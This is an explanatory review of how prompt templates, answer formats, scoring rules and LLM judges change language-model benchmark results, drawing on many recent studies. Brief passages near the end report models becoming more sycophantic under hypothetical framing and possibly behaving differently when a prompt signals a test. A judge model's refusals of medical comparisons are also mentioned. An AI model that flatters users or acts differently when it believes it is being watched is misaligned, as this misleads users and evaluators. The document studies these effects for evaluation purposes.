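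Another explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Su and colleagues studied a lookup task in which the model must find a key among the examples and return the matching value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separating character. Compared with a space, a line break raised the correct key's attention score, relative to the other keys, by 25%.

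This fits the idea that a good separator helps the model find the relevant example. But the comparison covers only one model, one task and two characters, and the task depends on lookup much more than an exam question does. Su and colleagues calculated the scores by feature ablation, which usually means removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. The scores may therefore measure each key's influence on the answer, which differs slightly from the attention it received.

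The best-supported explanation is label bias. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that models tend to favour answers that appear often among the solved examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in their training data. If a template strengthens one of these biases, the model will change its answer to items on which two options were almost equally likely. A strong enough bias could also push accuracy below chance, as in the stereotype task.

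Both correlations and an intervention support this explanation. When researchers estimate the bias and subtract it, the spread between templates usually shrinks, as the batch calibration results below show. But the explanation applies mainly to tasks with a fixed set of answers. It is less useful for explaining why GPT-4 wrote worse programs when its instructions were in JSON.

### Which recent models remain sensitive

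Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested small and large models with templates based on Sclar and colleagues' grammar. On 10 tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On some individual tasks, the two larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points. The study of separating characters found a much larger spread for GPT-4o, 45.6 points. The two results are compatible because GPT-4o is an older model and some of the 30 characters in that study made very strange templates.

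Reasoning models were even less sensitive to the prompt in an April 2026 study. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with three prompts. One simply asked for the answer. Another told the model it was an expert instructor and prescribed a method of reasoning. The third told it to reply with only a letter, although it could still reason first.

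On 1,037 questions, no model showed a statistically significant difference between the prompts. A noisy test can miss a real difference, so Ku also tested whether any difference was smaller than 2 percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 passed eight. Kimi K2 Thinking passed five and QwQ-32B four. Two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, passed none.

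Each small model's score changed by no more than 1.5 points between prompts, but its answers were too variable to establish equivalence, so this failure does not mean that the prompts had much effect. When Ku asked the models the same question five times with the same prompt, they gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of the questions. On a smaller test of 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter model had scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, but this apparent effect disappeared on the larger set.

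Ku's results are good evidence that the instructions made little difference to strong reasoning models on this test. They are weaker evidence about templates in general, because the prompts differed in their instructions, not in separators or labels, and models that score 97% to 99% have little room to vary. Even so, the perfect score in Ku's title depended on the prompt. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly only with the simplest prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 did so only with the other two.

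Average scores can also stay the same while individual answers change. *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, compares the original wording of each problem with a natural rewrite. The tested models scored about the same on both versions. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the share of problems solved in both versions was clearly lower than the score on either one. This gap was smaller for the strongest models. Some of it could be due to randomness, since a model that answers the same prompt twice may also be right only once. Repeating the test with the same wording would show how much of the gap is random.

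Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four open models from two families. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every item. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual items came from the interaction between template and item: a template helped with some items and hurt with others. Changing the template may therefore leave the total score almost unchanged while changing which items the model gets right.

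Among small models, size does not reliably predict stability across prompts. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured spread over four prompts in 10 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the spread was 8.4 points for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and 50 for the larger Mistral-7B. Across five benchmarks, size and spread were not significantly correlated. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the largest spread on every benchmark, reaching 91.6 points on SST-2. However, the scoring program read only the first character of each reply on multiple-choice items, which may penalise a model that starts by reasoning. General ability does not reliably predict stability either. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 did almost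 equally well on hard mathematics problems but differed sharply when they had to follow format constraints.

The effect of changing a prompt's format also depends on the type of question. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with questions about political views and values. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models but do not name the exact versions. For each item, they calculated consistency, the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. When they changed separators, spacing, capitals and layout, average consistency was 0.87 for factual questions and 0.74 for questions about views and values. When they replaced words with near-synonyms, the two averages were almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.93.

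A new template is more likely to change a model's answer to a survey question than to a factual question, which has a correct answer that a capable model can reach from many templates. A changed answer to a factual question moves the accuracy score slightly, but a changed answer to a question about immigration or religion may lead a researcher to attribute a different political position to the model.

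Templates therefore need the most careful testing with small open models, including small distilled reasoning models, and with questions about opinions and values. For leading models on factual and reasoning tests, one sensible template will usually give an average close to that of other sensible templates. Most of the models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so conclusions about newer models are largely extrapolated from this trend.

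### Which remedies work

Seleznyov and colleagues compared five ways of making a model less sensitive to templates. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples.

| Method | How it works | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts the model's average preference for each label | Significantly smaller spread on 6 of 8 models, higher accuracy on all 8 | Makes errors when one label is correct for most items |
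| Template ensemble | Averages the label probabilities over several templates | Significantly smaller spread on 4 of 8 models, lower accuracy | One bad template can spoil the average |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers that change when random tokens in the input change | Lowest average rank for quality of predictions | Needs several runs per item |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model on the same content in different layouts | Much higher accuracy, but smaller spread on only 1 of 8 models | Accuracy falls below the baseline when the training data come from another source |
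| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalises different predictions for the same content | Larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning on varied formats alone | Adds complexity without a benefit |

Batch calibration did best under normal conditions. It compares a label's log-probability on one item with the average for that label over a batch of items:

```
corrected score(y, item) = log p(y | item) - mean of log p(y | item) over the batch
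```

Suppose "yes" has an average log-probability 0.8 higher than "no" across the batch. If "yes" leads by only 0.3 on a particular item, the corrected answer becomes "no". This correction is sensible if the template caused the general preference for "yes", but the calculation gives the same result if the preference arose because most of the correct answers really are "yes".

Seleznyov and colleagues demonstrated the problem by making one label correct for 90% of the items. They ranked the methods by a measure that does not reward a model for always choosing the most common label. Batch calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2 (1 is best), and it fell below plain prompting. Batch calibration is therefore appropriate only when the labels are roughly balanced or the evaluator has a reliable estimate of how common each label is.

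The failure of fine-tuning is more surprising, but other researchers have found similar results. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with randomly varied separating characters, and it remained just as sensitive to them. They suspect this was because the training data contained no solved examples. Sadrieh offers another explanation. During training, different phrasings of the same content pulled 57% of the model's adjustable parameters in conflicting directions, so simple averaging cancelled part of what the model could have learned. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation on individual items in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. These results are promising, but they come from one master's thesis on four models.

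Most of these methods require access to the model's probabilities or parameters, which commercial developers often withhold. An evaluator can still run each item with several templates and take the most common answer. Seleznyov and colleagues found that this majority voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, without lowering accuracy. It works better than averaging probabilities because a single bad template has only one vote. Each added template requires another run of every item, and voting suits questions with short, comparable answers better than essays or programs.

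### Settling on a template

The first template should resemble a prompt that the model's users would plausibly write, wrapped in the correct chat template. Line breaks are a sensible way to separate examples because they were among the best separators in Su and colleagues' tests, and they are so ordinary that the evaluator is unlikely to seem to have chosen them to favour a model. If the examples and the question are in the same message, the prompt should also include an explanation of how the examples are separated.

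The evaluator can then write alternatives that keep the content the same, starting with the separators after descriptors and the numbering of options, which had the most consistent effects in Sclar and colleagues' tests. It helps to compare the results item by item and to count how often the model chooses each label. If a model answers "A" to a quarter of the questions with one template and to most of them with another, label bias is a likely cause. Repeating a run with the same template shows how many answers vary even when the format doesn't change. An evaluator comparing two models should test both with the alternatives, because a template that suits one may hurt the other enough to reverse their order.

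How much of this work is necessary depends on the claim. Sclar and colleagues accept a single format for a developer who has found one that works and will always use it. In that case, the score measures the system people will use. A claim about what the model itself can do requires several templates. If the evaluator adds calibration or majority voting, the score measures the model together with that method, so the report should also give the score without it.

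## Choose the answer format and the scoring rule

The evaluator also chooses the answer format and the scoring rule. Either choice can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. The table below shows how, using the invented train item from the first section, whose correct option is B, 15:25. In every row, the model has worked out the right time.

| Scoring rule | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
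| Compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token | It is about to write "The train arrives at 15:25", and A happens to be slightly more likely than B | Counts as A |
| Compare the probabilities of the full option texts | It would write "3:25 p.m.", so little probability is left for "15:25" | Another option may win |
| Require an exact match with "B" | It writes "15:25" | Counts as wrong |
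| Take the first capital letter from A to D | It writes "Adding 50 minutes gives 15:25, so B" | Counts as A |
| Read the "answer" field of a JSON object | It puts correct JSON inside a Markdown code block | The program finds no answer |
| Stop the reply after 20 tokens | It is still writing out correct steps | The program finds no answer |
| Give an LLM judge only the key "B" | It writes "twenty-five past three" | The judge cannot match it to B |

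### Letters, option texts and probabilities

In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer and takes the highest total:

```
score(answer) = Σ_i log P(token_i | prompt, token_1, ..., token_(i-1))
```

If the candidates are the option letters, the sum usually has only one term. But the model must also link each option to its letter, which is an auxiliary demand, and label bias can determine the answer when the scores are close.

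Scoring the full option texts removes the letters but makes the score depend on length. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and another has four with 0.6 each. The first gets 0.25 and the second about 0.13, although each token of the second was more predictable. Dividing each option's log probability by its number of tokens reverses the order. Either rule can favor some options over others, so the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the results.

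Log-likelihood scoring takes little compute, always produces an answer, and works with base models that have not learned to follow instructions. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it may measure behavior users never see, since a chat model normally writes a reply instead of choosing among four letters. Generated text is closer to ordinary use and leaves room for reasoning, but a person or program must then find the answer in it.

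### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For most benchmarks, they compared a conventional scoring rule with an LLM judge given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply.

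The largest difference was on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The order of the models was also more stable with the judge. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order. For the four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

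The templates help explain why log-likelihood scoring did so badly. Some label the options with letters and others with numbers, and one requires a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The natural first token of that reply is "I". If the scoring compares the probabilities of the four option labels at that point, all four are unlikely, and small biases can decide which one scores highest.

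But on the multiple-choice benchmarks, switching to the judge also changes what is scored, from the model's probabilities to its generated text. The improvement may therefore come from letting the model reply normally, and a simple program that extracted the chosen option from the same replies might have done as well. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, support this possibility. Both methods scored generated text there, and the conventional one, which used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, was as stable as the judge.

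The next table compares the stability of the rankings with the stability of individual answers. For the last column, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
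| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows are for the four open models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge's correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, probably because the commercial models differ more from the open models than the open models differ from one another. A high correlation across models of very different strength is therefore weak evidence that a test can rank models of similar strength.

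The human grading also limits the paper's conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Overall, 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates, while the other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, almost half of the questions had mixed results. The models always chose their most likely token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. On MATH, the solved examples changed along with the template, which may explain some of the changes. Average scores can stay stable even when results on individual questions change, as they did in Sadrieh's comparison of templates.

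The study does not overturn the earlier results on layout, because it tested different prompt changes and mostly different kinds of models. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword instructions, and all their models had been trained to follow instructions. Earlier work often varied separators and spacing and often used base models. Hua and colleagues also tested two older chat models and found the same reduction. With a judge scoring the answers, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.14 to 0.018, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. For chat models and reworded prompts, log-likelihood scoring and rigid matching can therefore greatly exaggerate how much the average score depends on the prompt. No one has tested whether a judge would also remove the effect of a colon on a base model.

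### When the program cannot read the answer

An evaluator who scores generated text should separate two quantities: the share of replies from which the program can extract an answer, called *parseability*, and the share of correct answers among those replies. If unreadable replies count as wrong, the reported accuracy is their product:

```
accuracy = parseability × accuracy among readable replies
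```

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measures how much accuracy and parseability vary with the requested answer format. The Format Sensitivity Index is the spread in accuracy across formats, and a companion index is the spread in parseability. Mehta collected 140,000 replies from four models to questions from seven benchmarks. The five formats were a bare answer, strict JSON, labelled lines, labelled lines between explicit markers, and reasoning followed by a final answer. The table gives the average spreads in percentage points.

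| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The large spreads come from formatting failures, as Phi-4's JSON replies show. The prompt forbade Markdown, but 85.3% of the replies began with the marks that open a Markdown code block. The program could read only 2.8% of all the JSON replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. Some of the unreadable replies must have had other defects, since nearly 15% of all the replies did not begin with a code block. The accuracy score reflects Phi-4's failure to follow the format and is almost no evidence about whether it knew the answers.

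Mehta reports a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and parseability. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because accuracy can't exceed parseability when unreadable replies count as wrong. The test also limited every reply to 24 tokens, which is very few for a format that asks for reasoning first. The spreads for the three smaller models therefore partly reflect this limit and the strictness of the program, and would probably shrink with more tokens and a more tolerant extraction rule. Qwen2.5-72B is the most informative case because its replies were readable in every format, and its accuracy hardly changed.

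Dividing accuracy by the share of replies that can be parsed does not fully correct for unreadable replies, because the readable ones may come disproportionately from easy questions or from questions on which the model skipped its reasoning. It is better to fix the answer extraction or the prompt until few replies are unreadable, and then score every reply.

### A prompt that hid what the models could do

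A defective answer format can also make a new method look useful. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a method in which a small additional network, the router, chooses which of a model's layers to skip and which to repeat for each question. The original study had reported that this improved accuracy on mathematics problems without retraining the model.

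The original prompt asked for the final answer alone, "formatted strictly as \boxed{ANSWER}". The scoring program looked for an answer in a box, and the software cut off each reply after 50 tokens. Some models wrote the placeholder word ANSWER in the box. Others began to explain their solution and ran out of tokens before reaching a box.

Westerhoff and colleagues compared six prompts on six models, using 10,000 questions. One prompt kept the original wording but added a solved example, "What is 1+1?", with 2 in the box. The table gives percentages.

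| Model | Accuracy, original prompt | Replies without a box | Replies copying the placeholder | Accuracy with the solved example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 16.3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 0.4 | 43.8 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 98.2 | 0.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 19.2 |

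The example showed the models what to put in the box. It can hardly have taught them any mathematics, and accuracy rose most where the original prompt had caused the most format failures. Based on results from the original prompt, someone could have concluded that Qwen3-32B was far worse at mathematics than the much smaller Llama model.

Westerhoff and colleagues used the repaired prompt in their main experiments, so that the router could improve accuracy only by choosing better sequences of layers. Its first choice was then always the model's normal sequence, so accuracy did not change. They also tested the original study's search method and questions. With the original prompt, the router improved only Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, two models for which that prompt broke the format. Using one fixed sequence of layers for every question improved them more. With the repaired prompt, neither the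 router nor the fixed sequence helped any model, so the apparent gain had come from repairing the format.

Even with the repaired prompt, 38.6% of Qwen3-32B's replies had no boxed answer because of the 50-token limit. On the second-hardest group of questions, its accuracy was 16.6% with a limit of 50 tokens, 57.6% with 512 and 70.6% with 1,024. The extra tokens let the model reach its answer, but they also let it reason for longer, so the gain isn't only a correction of the scoring. The limit matters even more for long answers, such as the Tower of Hanoi move lists discussed later.

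Choosing the setting with the most parseable replies can mean choosing a much less accurate one. On the hardest questions, a fixed sequence of layers made Qwen3-32B answer quickly. Only 16.2% of the replies lacked a boxed answer, but just 12.6% of the answers were correct. With its normal layers and 1,024 tokens, the model left 34.6% of replies without a boxed answer but got 37.0% right.

### Does forced JSON harm reasoning?

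Software often needs answers in JSON or another fixed structure. An evaluator can ask for the structure in the prompt or enforce it through *constrained decoding*, which blocks any next token that would break the format. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 dispute about whether this harms reasoning. Tam and colleagues had reported that models were less accurate when they reasoned inside a JSON structure than when they reasoned freely. The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair because the two conditions differed in more than the constraint.

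The dispute involved three possible causes: the instruction to use JSON, the blocking of tokens to enforce the format, and the need to reason and format at the same time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the first two in *The Format Tax*, which compared free answers with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science and logic problems. For six open models, the format instructions alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed one with the instructions alone.

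Scoring errors initially exaggerated the loss in accuracy. On the mathematics problems, the extraction program kept missing correct answers inside different kinds of markup, even after Lee and colleagues added software that recognises equivalent expressions. When they replaced the extraction program with an LLM judge, the measured loss shrank. The remaining loss was real, at least for the open models. Qwen3-8B solved 84.0% of the mathematics problems when it could answer freely, and about 9 percentage points fewer when it was told to answer in JSON but the format was not enforced.

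Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy from the instructions. Enforcing the format in software could still cause large losses in some cases. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 59.4 points when the software enforced XML, but by less than 3 points with the XML instructions alone. An evaluator therefore can't assume that because one format or one developer's software doesn't reduce accuracy, another won't either.

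Nguyen and colleagues provide a mathematical argument for why enforcement should not hurt the final answer itself. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning the model has already written, and Y* the correct answer. At each step t of that answer, Z_t is the total probability of the tokens that the format allows. The software removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the rest, so the probability of the correct answer becomes:

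```
P_constrained(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T)
```

Every Z_t is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall. It rises if the model would otherwise have given some probability to a forbidden token along the way. This argument requires that the format allow the correct answer and that the reasoning be the same with and without the constraint. A format that requires a whole number, for example, rules out 7/2. If the model has to reason inside the structure, blocking a token can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the constraint can then help or hurt.

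Their experiments fit this account. In one, a model reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of several names, and a second model used that reasoning to write the answer. Constraining only the second step raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for six Qwen models. Some of the gain came from ruling out invalid answers as well as bad formatting. Ruling out invalid answers is useful in a product, but in a test of ability it gives the model information about the answer.

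When the models instead reasoned inside a JSON field, Qwen3-8B scored 78.4%, higher than with the two-step method. Two newer Qwen models did worse on average, and their scores varied greatly between prompts and repeated runs. Reasoning under the constraint may also explain why Lee and colleagues found that enforcement slightly reduced performance, since the constraint covered the whole reply in their single-step tests.

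The 2024 dispute is therefore largely resolved. Demanding JSON can lower accuracy, as Tam and colleagues reported, but dottxt was right that blocking invalid tokens is not the main cause. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer, or by turning on hidden reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* reached the same conclusion for several ways of requesting JSON, and warned that forcing a model to fill in a function call without reasoning first can drastically lower accuracy.

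The choice of answer format needs the most care when testing very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models below 3 billion parameters, producing the required structure can use up a substantial part of the model's capacity. The resulting error is easy to overlook because the JSON is valid and only the answer inside it is wrong. Even if every response parses, the format may still be affecting the answers.

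### How reliable an LLM judge is

A judge can recognise that "fifty years" and "50 years" mean the same thing, while the word-matching rule that Hua and colleagues used for NarrativeQA gives the pair only half marks. Their judge agreed closely with the human graders on multiple-choice questions. Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The humans agreed with one another about equally well there, at 0.69, so some of the answers were hard to grade.

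But a judge is also a language model with a prompt. Hua and colleagues changed the tested models' templates while keeping the judge's prompt fixed for each benchmark, so the small deviations they found don't measure how much the scores would change with a different judge prompt.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this directly with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw each item under two wordings of the same instruction. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Because a judge can also disagree with itself when nothing changes, they repeated each prompt and subtracted that disagreement:

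```
effect of wording = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical repeats
```

Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The reduction was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from the same developer may share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran a stricter test that did not count them as independent evidence. In that test, only the effects on coherence ratings and true-or-false judgments clearly exceeded the 2 points the researchers considered meaningful. Reducing the five-point scale to high and low cut the effect on coherence ratings to 7.4 points.

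None of these tasks involves comparing a reply with an answer key. Matching "the train arrives at 15:25" to the key "15:25" mostly requires reading, rather than the knowledge needed to judge whether a statement is true. The wording probably has less effect when there is a key, but the study does not measure this. It also includes no OpenAI models. Very noisy judges can appear stable because their agreement is already low and cannot fall much further.

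Smaller studies also suggest that a judge model's verdicts can change with its prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent judge prompts on 10 questions, with 20 runs each. The majority verdict was the same on eight questions for GPT-4o-mini and on seven for GPT-4.1-mini, but 10 questions are far too few to estimate a reliable rate. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), no judge prompt was consistently best, and prompts closer in meaning did not produce more consistent verdicts. The paper also suggests that judge prompts with similar overall results can give different individual verdicts, as can happen with the tested model's templates.

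A judge may also refuse to answer. In *JudgeSense*, one Claude Sonnet model declined about a quarter of the passage comparisons, which came from medical texts, while most other judges declined none. If a harness treats a missing verdict as "incorrect", the tested model loses marks for the judge's refusal, mainly on sensitive subjects.

### Setting up the scoring

For most tests of reasoning or knowledge, the safest format lets the model reason freely and then state its answer on a clearly marked last line. A trivial solved example shows this form better than a placeholder, which the model may copy. The token limit should be high enough that very few replies reach it. Log-likelihood scoring is still reasonable for base models if the prompt ends exactly where a candidate answer would naturally begin.

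An extraction program should handle known variations, such as a letter in brackets, an option's full text, or JSON in a code block. Before relying on it, the evaluator should read a sample of the replies it marked wrong and some it marked right, since a tolerant rule can pick up a correct letter by accident. An evaluator who saves every complete reply can correct the program and rescore without rerunning the model. In a comparison of two models, the evaluator should use the corrected program to score both.

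A judge is most useful for replies that the program cannot score. It should receive the question, any answer options and the correct answer, and return only "match" or "no match". Scoring a subset of replies twice with the same judge prompt and once with a reworded one shows how much of the disagreement between runs comes from wording. Comparing the judge's results with human grades on the same subset shows whether the judge is right. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured judge prompt as a new measuring instrument, so reordering the grading criteria means repeating these checks.

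The evaluator should report accuracy alongside the shares of replies that were unreadable, cut off or refusals, and should count the judge's refusals separately from the model's. If the intended use requires strict JSON, the evaluator can publish two scores from the same replies: one that counts any correct answer and one that also requires valid JSON. The difference shows how many correct answers a developer could recover by fixing the formatting. To find out whether requiring JSON also weakens the model's reasoning, the evaluator needs a separate run in which the model can answer in any format.

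## Check what the surrounding text suggests to the model

The words around an item can carry information about which answer is correct, while layout such as a colon or line break carries almost none. For example, a heading such as "Trick questions" hints at a surprising answer, because trick questions usually have one. People rely on such cues too, often rightly. An evaluator therefore has to determine whether a cue only changed how the problem looked or gave the model a good reason to answer differently. The table shows some cues that could surround the train item from the first section.

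| Kind of cue | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | "Here is a riddle" above the question | An answer based on wordplay |
| Role | "You are a poet" before the question | A verse about trains that gives no time |
| Hypothetical framing | "Imagine a country where this train runs" | Invented facts about the railway |
| Irrelevant detail | "The 15:15 bus is usually full" | A preference for 15:15 |
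| Hint | "Remember to carry past the hour" | A correct answer with less work |
| Sign of a test | "Question 12 of 40, one mark" | Behaviour that differs from ordinary use |

Other genres can also affect the output. A model may give only an option letter after an exam heading, or continue the narrative after a story.

A cue can also change a model's judgments while barely changing its overall accuracy. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They compared a neutral prompt with prompts that emphasised one of these answers. With the contradiction prompt, Qwen3-4B recognised 97.0% of the contradictions, up from 80.7% with the neutral prompt, but only 77.8% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed, down from 87.4%. Its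 overall accuracy went from 85.8% to 86.4%. The direction of this shift was predictable from what the prompt said, unlike the direction of a shift caused by a new separator.

### Plain questions worded as riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a question looks like a riddle but has a plain answer. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Both versions end with "How is this possible?"

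Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and no model used an extended reasoning mode. One hundred adults recruited through Princeton University each answered six questions on paper, three of each kind, with no time limit. The main scoring accepted unexpected answers if they were logically valid.

The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of the original riddles it could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

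| Model | Real riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) | Riddles recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

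The explanations suggest that the models failed on altered riddles mostly because they looked for a trick that was no longer there, which they did in 90.8% of their wrong answers. People more often made the reverse mistake, taking the question literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to real riddles. The models did adjust somewhat, using a trick or unusual interpretation for 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, while people did so for 63.3% and 11.6%.

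Memory explains part of the models' pattern. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. But a model can remember a riddle and still solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, yet their scores on the altered versions differed by more than 50 percentage points.

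The experiment therefore combines two cues, the general style of a riddle and the resemblance to a particular riddle. It also lacks a neutral version of the altered questions, such as "A cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night. On which day does he leave?" Without this control, the gap between real and altered riddles does not measure the effect of the wording, because the two versions have different correct answers. Asking "How is this possible?" also implies there is something to explain, so looking for a trick is somewhat reasonable. The comparison with people is also uneven because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but could not do the same for the models.

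Fascendini and colleagues go too far in concluding that current models lack the flexibility to choose a suitable way of reasoning, given Gemini 3.1 Pro's result and the absence of reasoning modes in their tests. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of 149 altered puzzles, found that the reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% and GPT-4o 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The two models differ in more than their use of reasoning, but the result suggests that reasoning modes might have raised the scores on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles without eliminating the errors.

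### Hypothetical framing and signs of a test

Hypothetical framing places a request in an imagined situation. A small training project in July 2026 tested this and other kinds of rephrasing on 14 models, using evaluations of honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user). The participants generated 26 variations, ranging from typos to changes in tone, but had only two or three base prompts per evaluation. They ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

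Hypothetical framing consistently raised sycophancy scores. The increase was larger for less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. Most other variations had inconsistent effects across models and evaluations. With so many comparisons and so few base prompts, even the result for hypothetical framing needs to be repeated with new prompts. The project measured behaviour rather than ability, so a model that flatters more in an imagined conversation may be just as able to give an honest opinion.

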